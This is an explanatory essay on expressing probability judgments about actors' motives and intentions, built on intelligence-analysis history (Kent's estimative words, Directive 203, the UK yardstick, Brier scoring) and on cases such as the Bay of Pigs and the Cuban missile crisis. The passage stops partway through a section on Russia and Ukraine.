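# How AI systems should express likelihood judgments about actors' motives and intentions

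## Motives, intentions and probability: the basic concepts

A likelihood judgment states how probable something is, in words ("it will probably rain") or in numbers ("a 30% chance of default"). People readily make such judgments about what others want and plan. They now also ask AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, to judge questions such as why a central bank raised interest rates or what a government will do next. An assistant seldom has enough evidence to answer with certainty, so it needs a way to express its uncertainty. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from intelligence analysis, weather forecasting and the philosophy of action.

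In an invented case, the government of Northland moves 90,000 troops to its border with Southland in March and calls the move an exercise. A user asks an AI assistant why Northland is doing this and whether it will invade.

### Motive, intention and outcome forecast

The user's "why" is a question about motive, the reason an actor does something. Northland's leaders may want to scare Southland out of joining an alliance, or to look strong before an election. An intention is what an actor has decided or plans to do, such as crossing the border in May, or staying put until Southland signs a treaty and then going home. Answering "Will it invade?" requires an outcome forecast, which is a probability for an event that people will see happen or not happen by a set date. The user gave no date, so the assistant has to supply one, as in "Northland's troops will cross the border before 30 June."

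"Why" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which roughly justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to justify it and is guided by. A motive is a motivating reason. If a user asks about the motive for the deployment, an assistant that explains whether the deployment is defensible is answering a different question.

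An analyst can know an actor's motive without knowing their intention, or the reverse. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) treated motive as the broader concept, partly because some motives concern the past. A man who kills his brother's killer out of revenge is responding to something that has already happened. If Northland is punishing Southland for shelling a border town last year, knowing that motive does little to help predict what Northland's troops will do next. A leaked attack order would give the date of the attack but not the reason for it.

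Intentions and forecasts can be expressed in the same words. Northland's president tells his generals "we will cross in May", and the assistant tells the user "they will cross in May". Anscombe distinguished intentions from forecasts by what would justify them. The president would give reasons for crossing, while the assistant would give evidence that a crossing is coming. She compared a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has written the wrong thing down. Like the detective, an assistant is always describing someone else's actions, so a mismatch means its description is wrong.

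Massing troops does not show that an invasion has begun, or even that anyone has planned one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes preparing to bake, by buying flour and eggs, from beginning to bake, by turning on the oven the following week. Northland's troop build-up is like buying the flour, though governments also mass troops as a signal to their neighbours, without planning to invade. Intentions can be conditional too. If Northland plans to invade unless Southland gives way by June, answering only yes or no to "does it intend to invade?" will mislead.

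Some arithmetic shows how far an intention and an outcome can diverge. Suppose the assistant puts 60% on Northland's having already decided to invade unless Southland concedes, and gives that decision a 50% chance of ending in an invasion by 30 June, since Southland may well concede. If Northland has not decided, the assistant allows 10% for its deciding and acting in time. The outcome forecast is then

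0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

So Northland probably intends to invade if that condition is met, but it probably will not invade. An assistant that reports only one of these judgments will give the user the wrong idea about the other.

### Why motives are harder to state as probabilities

Observers cannot directly perceive the thoughts of Northland's leaders, so they have to work from what the leaders do and say. The political scientist O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why Did They Do That?*, calls this the fundamental problem of reason attribution. Even the leaders' sincere account may be wrong, since people deceive themselves about their motives and sometimes make up reasons after the fact. O'Mahoney confines his analysis to individuals, but Northland is a government, and each member of a twelve-person cabinet may have agreed to the deployment for a different reason.

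An actor can also have several motives at once. O'Mahoney thinks this may be normal, and one of his examples is an invasion that attracts a leader because it demonstrates resolve, satisfies opinion at home and brings in resources. The assistant might judge it 80% probable that Northland wants concessions from Southland and 60% probable that it wants to impress voters. These figures can add up to 140% because both motives can be present. To get figures that must sum to 100%, the assistant would have to divide the possibilities into combinations. If it puts 50% on both motives together, that leaves 30% for concessions alone, 10% for voters alone and 10% for neither. The probabilities of "invades by 30 June" and "does not" must already sum to 100%, since exactly one of them will be true.

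The question of which motive was the main one may have no answer. O'Mahoney points out that an actor may need all of its reasons together, and would not have acted if any one had been missing. One motive can also serve another. He borrows the example of a tariff on cars, which is meant to cut Japanese imports in order to support the price of American cars, in order to keep the industry alive, and so on up to an end as general as someone's peace of soul. If one analyst explains the Northland build-up by "security" and another by "keeping Southland out of the alliance", they may be describing the same motive at different levels of generality.

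An actor may also not have decided what to do. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for fellow intelligence analysts, Sherman Kent imagines an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is as good as fact. The airfield is "almost certainly" military, which somebody knows even if the officer does not, and Kent thinks the evidence goes about 90% of the way to establishing this. The officer adds that the owners will probably lengthen the runway, but this may be something "no man alive can know", because the owners may not have decided. Northland's president may be similarly undecided in March. A forecast of the outcome can include the chance that he decides later. But if he has settled on neither invading nor withdrawing, he does not yet intend either, and there is not yet a motive for an invasion he has not chosen,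 though there is one for the build-up.

Finally, events often don't show what an actor wanted or intended. In O'Mahoney's example, a leader who signs a cease-fire may want lasting peace, or she may want to rest her troops before attacking again. If Northland's troops go home in June, the president may have bluffed successfully or dropped a real plan to invade. If they invade, the invasion is consistent with every motive on the list. Archives may open decades later, but O'Mahoney argues that people don't reliably give their true reasons in private either.

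O'Mahoney argues that evidence about motives, though imperfect like the evidence for any empirical claim, can still favour one explanation over another. The evidence has to show more than that a motive would make sense. For years political scientists explained crisis behaviour by "audience costs", the idea that leaders make threats in public so that backing down will hurt them at home. The idea was plausible and solved several puzzles, but O'Mahoney reports that when researchers studied actual crises, they found hardly any sign that leaders had reasoned that way.

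### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is. It doesn't indicate the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it, which is called analytic confidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets rules for US intelligence agencies, applies likelihood to an event or development and confidence to the analyst's basis for the judgment. To keep readers from confusing the two, it bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

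In the Northland case, the quality of the evidence and the assistant's certainty about the outcome can move in opposite directions. On the first day, in March, the assistant has one news report and a general impression that most build-ups end without a war. It can judge that Northland will likely withdraw without invading, and admit that it has little evidence. By mid-May, reporters have found field hospitals and fuel dumps near the border, and leaked minutes show that the cabinet is evenly split and waiting on a vote in Southland that every poll shows as tied. The evidence is now very good, but the chance of invasion is about even.

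Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, make the same point with elections, where "fifty percent" may come from a rigorous study of a tied race or from someone who has not looked at it. They also think that "confidence" combines three separate things. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how far the judgment rests on facts about this case instead of prior belief. The second is the range of reasonable opinion. In March, sensible analysts might put the chance of invasion anywhere from 10% to 60%, but in May only between 45% and 55%. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much further work would be likely to change the estimate. If tomorrow's satellite pictures could change the estimate substantially, the user may want to wait for them. If the answer depends on a president who has yet to decide, more research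 may not improve even a shaky estimate.

Sources disagree about whether every pairing of likelihood and confidence makes sense. The US National Intelligence University (2024) calls it nonsensical to claim with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a similar real case. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence in this judgment because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. The example is imperfect, because Friedman and Zeckhauser later rate the al-Kibar evidence above the evidence on Osama bin Laden's hiding place. Still, they seem right that someone can coherently hold a near-certain judgment with low confidence. A doctor can be nearly sure that a patient does not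 have a rare disease before running any tests, because so few people have it. The background rate cannot justify near-certainty about an invasion tomorrow, because on most days no country invades another. Near-certainty would have to come from evidence about the case, which is probably why the university's example sounds so odd.

The word "confidence" can also cause confusion. In research on language models, it usually means the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, as it does in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). An intelligence analyst would call that probability a likelihood.

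### Calibration and the Brier score

A major advantage of outcome forecasts is that people can check them against what happens. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so if the assistant gives invasion a 70% chance and Northland's troops go home, the assistant may still be well calibrated.

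The usual measure for scoring forecasts comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its common form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 0.7:

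- if Northland invades, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

(Brier's own formula also adds the squared error on "does not happen", so for yes-or-no events his scores are exactly twice these and run from 0 to 2.)

Because the error is squared, an assistant gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it believes a claim is 70% likely and states a probability *q*, its expected score is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², where lower is better. Stating 0.7 gives 0.21, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

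Among 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained about 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance below 20%, but only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three out of ten occasions. Someone who said "30%" every time would have had the opposite problem, with perfect calibration but no ability to tell which occasions were more likely to be wet. That person would score 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, against roughly 0.10 for the actual forecasts. Researchers call the missing ability discrimination. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured it separately from calibration when they graded more than 1,500 intelligence forecasts.

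Scoring a forecast requires an outcome to compare it with, recorded as 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. "Northland's troops will cross the border before 30 June" will have such an outcome, but "Northland massed its troops to impress voters" may never have one, so motive judgments need their own scoring methods.

### The options open to an assistant

An assistant that will not answer the user flatly can still answer in several ways.

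| Option | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Everyday hedge | "Northland might invade, but it could just be applying pressure." |
| Fixed scale | "An invasion before 30 June is unlikely", where a published table ties "unlikely" to a range of percentages |
| Word with its range | "An invasion before 30 June is unlikely (20–45%)." |
| Number | "There is about a 30% chance of an invasion before 30 June." |
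| Rival explanations without odds | "The build-up fits an attempt to win concessions. It also fits an election display, or real preparation for war." |
| Declining to guess | "There is no sound basis for saying what Northland's leaders intend." |

The table uses ODNI's range for "unlikely"; British analysts have their own scale. A number can be less precise than it looks, because speakers often round to multiples of five, as Ulmer and colleagues note. Listeners tend to take a round figure as approximate, so "30%" implies less precision than "31%".

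These options can be combined. In Policy Options, David Mandel quotes an intelligence forecast that it was "very unlikely" (1/10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A government can make that decision in secret, so the forecast is closer to a judgment of intention than a forecast that it "will cross the border" would be.

Kent reserved the word "possible" for important matters on which an analyst could give no odds, and he wanted nobody to add modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". By convention, his colleagues could not write that something was impossible to estimate. When they tried, he recalled, the officials they served would often ask what they were paid for.

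## Written standards for intelligence analysts

### Kent and the Yugoslavia estimate

Kent made his rule about "possible" after a misunderstanding over Yugoslavia. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for senior officials, on the chance that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. About twenty experts had worked on the draft. They wrote that nobody could determine which course the Kremlin was likely to take, but that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

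A few days later, as Kent tells it, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the man because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. One had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. Kent blamed the words, but colleagues who put the chance of an invasion at 20% and 80% also disagree about the invasion itself, and the vague phrase let them sign the same sentence without finding that out.

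In March 1951, Kent could not tell whether the Kremlin had made a decision about an attack. It might have decided to attack and kept the decision secret, or it might not have decided at all, like the owners of the airfield in his later example. He thought the board should give its readers a judgment of the odds in either case.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to match words to numbers. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, then saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" 75% (give or take 12), "chances about even" 50% (give or take 10), "probably not" 30% (give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (give or take 5).

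Kent worried about how readers would take the lower half of the probability scale. If his office wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, it would mean there was about one chance in four that he would. Kent admitted that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would probably sound more dismissive than the writer intended.

Some colleagues liked the table and pinned it to their walls, while others laughed at it. The most serious resistance came from people Kent called the "poets", who thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They wanted to be able to write, for example, that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind, or that it was "distinctly possible" somebody had primed him. The poets argued that nobody had the evidence to write "probably" there, and that a term for particular odds would make the writer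 look silly. Kent wanted to cut "well" and "distinctly" because they hinted at odds without stating any. Both sides seem to have agreed that the evidence about a leader's thinking could not support odds, but they disagreed about whether it was acceptable to hint at them.

Kent also objected to some verbs that analysts used to describe other people's states of mind. An analyst who writes that the Soviets are "willing to risk" a crisis implies judgments about how probable the Soviets think the crisis is and how bad they think it would be, without committing to either.

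The poets' best argument was that many readers were poets too, and would not notice the precision the writer had worked for. Kent deplored this but accepted it. Foster soon left, and Kent gave up on an official vocabulary. People kept adding synonyms, including some people he could not overrule. He recalled that the CIA's director introduced "we believe" as an equivalent of "probable". According to Dhami's *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (2018), neither the CIA nor any other intelligence organisation adopted his proposal at the time. She cites a study by Friedman and Zeckhauser of 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994, the three decades after Kent's article. Only 4% contained numerical odds, and 18% gave no indication of how uncertain the forecast was.

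Kent's office sometimes had to respond to questions it could not answer. Officials once required it to set out how a country might divide a future stockpile of fissionable material among weapons that did not exist yet, a decision the country itself might not have made. The office avoided the word "estimate", called such papers "intelligence assumptions for planning", and overprinted the tables in red with a warning not to use them without the cautions in the text.

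### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, went further than Kent and printed numbers. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to Pentagon officials, above all Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, who disliked phrases such as "it is believed". DIA's leaders were receptive. General Daniel Graham had worked under Kent, and when he ran DIA's work on estimates, the agency printed Kent's table inside the cover of each one. General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency during 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could be more precise too.

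The trial began in January 1976. In selected reports, analysts gave the probability that a judgment was valid as a percentage and their confidence in the source material as a letter from A (high) to C (low). At the end DIA asked 750 readers of one report series whether these ratings were useful, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages and said the numbers increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. They found expressions of uncertainty most useful in reports on current events, somewhat less useful in longer-range estimates and least useful in reference material. In July DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgments in that series.

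This is modest evidence for using numbers. Only 17% of the readers replied, and those who liked the format may have been more likely to reply. DIA asked whether they found it useful, not whether they understood the judgments better. Greater confidence in DIA's judgments is good only if it was warranted, and Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote these reports, told Marchio that the agency did not consistently track the judgments' accuracy. He also thought that some analysts had too little training.

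Several analysts in the trial warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data, or an analyst's "hunch" about the future, justified. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts later gave similar reasons for avoiding numbers, and that some also feared managers would use the numbers to grade them. The agencies offered courses in probability to support the new practice, but one CIA employee who took the training found no support afterward for applying any of it to political analysis.

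DIA kept the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years. Marchio has not found a definitive reason why it stopped, but he gives most weight to the departure of the trial's backers, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Eugene Tighe, the next director, had doubted that anyone could usefully quantify uncertainty. Demand was also weaker than the Pentagon's complaints had suggested. In 1977 a CIA research centre drew on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence and found them mostly content with "probably" and "likely", even though these words did not mean the same to every reader. None of them mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow.

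### Directive 203

The agencies returned to the problem after their mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2005 the National Intelligence Council began including a box in its National Intelligence Estimates to explain its terms, ranking the probability words without attaching percentages. Analysts were to use "might" when they could not assess the likelihood, much as Kent had used "possible". They were to use "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event with consequences serious enough to mention.

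ODNI issued its *Analytic Standards*, formally Intelligence Community Directive 203, in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015 with a version that ties words to percentages. This version has seven percentage bands and two sets of terms for them, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set, and those who mix them must note that the paired terms mean the same thing. While ODNI was still drafting this version, Marchio reported that it would let analysts use numbers. The signed text requires "one of the following sets of terms", and it is unclear whether a percentage alone would satisfy that requirement.

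Senior officials complained that the agencies' confidence statements were confusing, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences in the National Intelligence Council's products and the President's Daily Brief. Two years later ODNI extended the rule to every product that uses confidence levels. In the invented Northland case, an analyst would have to write "Northland will likely withdraw. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because..." instead of "We have moderate confidence that Northland will likely withdraw."

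ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. For example, an analyst might have information that 90,000 troops are at Northland's border, assume that the president controls the army, and judge that he wants concessions. If the judgment depends on the assumption, the analyst should say so and explain what would follow if the assumption proved wrong.

Analysts must also consider alternatives, including "differing hypotheses to explain events". This requirement suits questions about motive better than the probability table does, because ODNI describes likelihood as applying to "an event or development", and a motive is not clearly either. For Northland, the analyst would assess three explanations (a bid for concessions, an election display and real preparation for war) and name the signs that would favour one over the others. New field hospitals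 near the border would be evidence of war preparation and against an election display. Analysts must not avoid a hard judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong, and they should state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to check the judgment later.

Later technical amendments did not change any of this. The probability table and the rule on confidence have the same wording in ODNI's 2015 text and in the amended one. The amendments made the analytic ombuds, who handles complaints about biased or politicised analysis, an independent post, and they required annual training in the standards. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of these documents, includes 2025 amendments to other directives but none to Directive 203. That is only weak evidence that nobody has revised it since, because the list also omits the earlier technical amendments.

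### The same word on different scales

British analysts use a scale called the "probability yardstick", which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate research for governments. Both scales have seven levels.

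| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
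| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% | very likely | 90–100% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

"Unlikely" can mean anything from 0% to 45%, depending on which probability scale the writer uses. An American analyst may call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". If an AI assistant writes "unlikely" without naming a scale, readers can't tell which range it means.

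The IPCC's probability bands also differ in that they overlap. A result with a 97% probability is both "very likely" and "likely", because "likely" covers everything from 66% up. American analysts use "likely" only for probabilities up to 80%, so their readers can infer that the analyst is not close to certain.

This can change what a reader learns about Northland. The earlier arithmetic put its conditional decision to invade at 60% and an actual invasion at 34%. In American or British terms the decision is "likely" and the invasion "unlikely". On the IPCC's scale both are "about as likely as not", and the contrast disappears. (The IPCC treats its boundaries as fuzzy, so an author might stretch "unlikely" to cover 34%.)

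The gaps in the British yardstick cause less trouble than they seem to, because its bands begin and end on multiples of five. An analyst who thinks in steps of five points will find a term for every value except 50%. The band just below 50%, "realistic possibility", has the same form as the "serious possibility" that misled Kent's readers. The yardstick gives its phrase a numerical range, but that helps only readers who know the table.

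The probability bands in the American standard meet at their edges, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Dhami thinks this could make it hard to choose a term near a boundary. She also objects that the bands differ in width, which forces analysts to be less precise in some parts of the scale than in others. "Unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points. Forecasting records provide a measure of how much accuracy analysts lose by rounding to seven bands.

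The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look too precise. The analysts in DIA's trial had the same worry. The yardstick applies to the likelihood "that a statement is true" as well as to events, so a British analyst can use it for a motive. IPCC authors would probably handle a motive differently. When a quantity is ambiguous or unmeasurable, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to describe the evidence and how far experts agree, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement", instead of giving a likelihood. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". Where the evidence is good enough, they prefer a numerical range such as 90–95% to any of the words in the table.

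A written standard shows how an institution wants its staff to write, but it is poor evidence of what readers understand. Dhami found no empirical basis for Kent's table, the American scale or an older British one. The UK government says that academic research informed its current terms and that it matched them as closely as possible to an average reader's understanding. Experiments can test whether readers do take "realistic possibility" to mean 40–50%.

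### The dispute over confidence levels

Under Directive 203, analysts must convey their confidence in the basis for a major judgment. ODNI says this confidence may rest on factors including the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". According to a National Intelligence University paper written with information up to April 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, most agencies used these three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also counted the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance that someone was deceiving them.

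These differences would matter for the mid-May forecast about Northland, which rests on the leaked cabinet minutes. Under Cardillo's 2013 guidance, which treated confidence as mainly a matter of trust in the sources, an analyst who trusts the minutes should report high confidence in a forecast of about even odds. A British analyst would use three criteria: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the situation. The minutes would help with the first, but the forecast would do worse on the third because the government has yet to decide, and the rating might well drop to moderate. The National Intelligence Council's box allows high confidence when the information is good "and/or" the nature of the issue permits a solid judgment, so an analyst could probably defend either rating.

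The National Intelligence University paper also raises a deeper problem. Analysts use the same factors, such as their sources and assumptions, to judge both how probable an event is and how confident they are in that probability. If weak evidence has already moved a forecast from 80% to 60%, it is unclear whether the analyst should count that weakness again by lowering the confidence rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by having authors assign a likelihood to an event only where confidence is high or very high. Intelligence analysts would find that rule hard to follow because they often have to give odds on poor evidence.

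The university's paper offered four options: write better guidance, rebuild the confidence levels on firmer foundations, replace them with something else, or do nothing. It asked readers to vote instead of choosing one. It also noted that most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence, which gives a reader very little information.

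## Historical cases of estimates about intent

An estimate of what somebody will do can fail in three ways. Readers may misread the words, as the State Department did with "serious possibility" in the Yugoslavia estimate. The analysts may judge the probability badly, or they may judge it reasonably and the unlikely thing happens anyway. Officials are surprised in all three cases, but a published table of probability words can prevent only misreading.

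### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, reviewed the plan that February. In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, they listed the plan's shortcomings and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

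David Gray, the officer who drafted the assessment, meant "fair" as a warning, like a C on a school test. Fifteen years later, he told a historian that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten (Friedman, 2019, *War and Chance*). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also recalled reading the phrase as a warning, but David Shoup, the head of the Marines, recalled concluding that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. The exiles landed on 17 April and were beaten within three days.

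People who quoted "fair chance" also tended to leave out the conditions it depended on. The Chiefs were fairly optimistic about the landing, but wrote that ultimate success would require a large popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, McNamara told the official inquiry that he had understood the chance of uprisings to be perhaps four or five in ten. Without follow-on forces, the plan needed an uprising to succeed, so on that estimate its chances were at most 50%, even before counting the risks of the landing.

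The Chiefs' February paper had also judged a different operation. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, it was about a landing near the port of Trinidad, close to mountains where the exiles could carry on as guerrillas. In March the CIA moved the landing about 100 miles west, to the swamps around the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but preferred the old one. General Wheeler, who directed their staff, told the inquiry that he had given the new plan "less than a fair chance", and that the Chiefs could not have considered it for more than 48 hours. On the eve of the landing, Kennedy called off the next morning's air strikes.

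On the scale in Directive 203, a 30% chance is "unlikely". A fixed scale could probably have prevented this misreading, because supporters would have found it hard to use "the plan is unlikely to succeed" as an endorsement. The invasion might still have gone ahead. McNamara thought the odds were marginal and still wanted to proceed, partly because he expected no other chance to overthrow Castro without using Americans. Kennedy's remaining doubts eased after a telegram from a Marine colonel who had visited the exiles and shared their confidence. A scale also would not have made it clear that the February odds were for a plan that had since been abandoned.

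### Percentages at Abbottabad

In April 2011 Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30% or 40%. Other estimates reportedly clustered around 70% or 80%. Obama said the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he ended up treating it as a 50-50 chance before the raid confirmed that bin Laden was there.

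This question was easier than most in this field because it concerned where a man was, which somebody in Pakistan knew, rather than what he wanted or would decide. The difficulty was deciding what to do with several numerical estimates at once; nobody misread a probability word.

In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman argued that by settling on 50–50 Obama had given the most weight to the least credible estimates. The four groups of estimates, taken as 95%, 75%, 60% and 35%, have an unweighted average of about 66%, which is above 50% and rises further if the sceptical teams count for less because their job was to argue against. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure and state separately how far new information might shift it. James Clapper, who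 was director of national intelligence when the estimates were made, later called the percentages "not particularly meaningful" because they were all subjective judgment anyway.

Clapper is right that the figures were subjective, but so was Obama's 50-50 estimate, and Obama had to act on some estimate. The error made little difference because he ordered the raid believing the odds were even, and a higher figure would only have strengthened the case for it. It would have mattered if he had thought the raid worth the risk only above, say, 60%.

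A fixed scale would have helped Obama very little. On the American scale, everything from 60% to 80% becomes "likely", the sceptics' figures become "unlikely", and 95% falls on the line between "very likely" and "almost certain". He would have heard the same disagreement in less detail. An assistant that finds three analysts giving different odds for the same event faces a similar choice. If it lists the estimates without saying how much weight each deserves, it leaves the user to weigh them, which is the hardest part.

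### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In September 1962, as Soviet arms arrived in Cuba at a growing rate, US intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate on the build-up. They began by saying they believed its "main purpose" was to strengthen Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that basing medium-range missiles on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they then understood it. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

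Sherman Kent, whose office produced the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for his colleagues. The article reprints the estimate's conclusions, which give no odds for the missiles, although Kent had drawn up his table of odds years earlier. He summarized the conclusions as "unlikely" and later in the article called the original judgment "highly unlikely". An official who cabled a summary the day before the estimate came out also chose "unlikely", but added "unless there is a radical change in Soviet policy" (State Department, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*). In Kent's vocabulary, "unlikely" meant about a 25% chance. He treated "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", so "highly unlikely" should mean something nearer 7%.

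A planner might well treat a 25% chance of nuclear missiles differently from a 7% chance, and a fixed scale would have forced the agencies to choose between the two. But the scale would not have corrected their judgment. Every version of the estimate reached the same conclusion, and readers understood it.

Kent argued, roughly, that the odds had been reasonable and something unlikely had happened. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them at most should have given anyone pause, and none had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, his analysts reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about Cuba, so the analysts concluded that they would not run such a risk. When the missiles were discovered, the United States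 reacted much as the analysts had expected. Kent believed that Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans, and that no method of estimating could show when a leader was about to make "a dramatically wrong decision".

*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), published in the CIA's own journal, criticised Kent's defence. The analysts had assumed that Moscow understood American anger about Castro, and Smith found no indication in Kent's article that anyone had tested this assumption. They also seem not to have considered how the risk might look to Khrushchev, who calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. The CIA's director, John McCone, had been arguing since August that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba.

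Smith has the better argument, because he can point to a weak step in the reasoning from motive to forecast and does not have to rely on how things turned out. The analysts had the motive largely right, since Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba, and the missiles' wider strategic value appears to have been a secondary reason. But they missed that missiles could serve the same purpose as the defensive weapons. Kent conceded that they had not argued that the Soviets might hope to use missiles to "raise the deterrent still higher".

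By 1964 everybody knew that the forecast had been wrong, but Kent may still have misjudged the Soviets' motive. He speculated that they had seen American resolve soften after setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, reports that Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive rather than weak.

Kent had considered and rejected two ways of avoiding the error. Analysts could have written that the Soviets might do this or might do that, which he thought useless to a planner, or they could have warned of the worst case, which would teach readers to ignore them. Smith describes a third way, which has since become normal practice. The analyst still gives a judgment, but states the assumption it depends on and describes what could happen if that assumption is wrong. In 1962, analysts might have called missiles unlikely on the assumption that Moscow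 expected an American attack in response, and then asked how sure anyone was of that assumption.

### Russia and Ukraine

Some European governments seem to have made a similar mistake sixty years later. In the winter of 2021–22, the United States shared intelligence with its allies about the Russian forces massing around Ukraine. American and British officials warned that Russia was about to invade. French and German officials saw the same build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. After the invasion, Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options.

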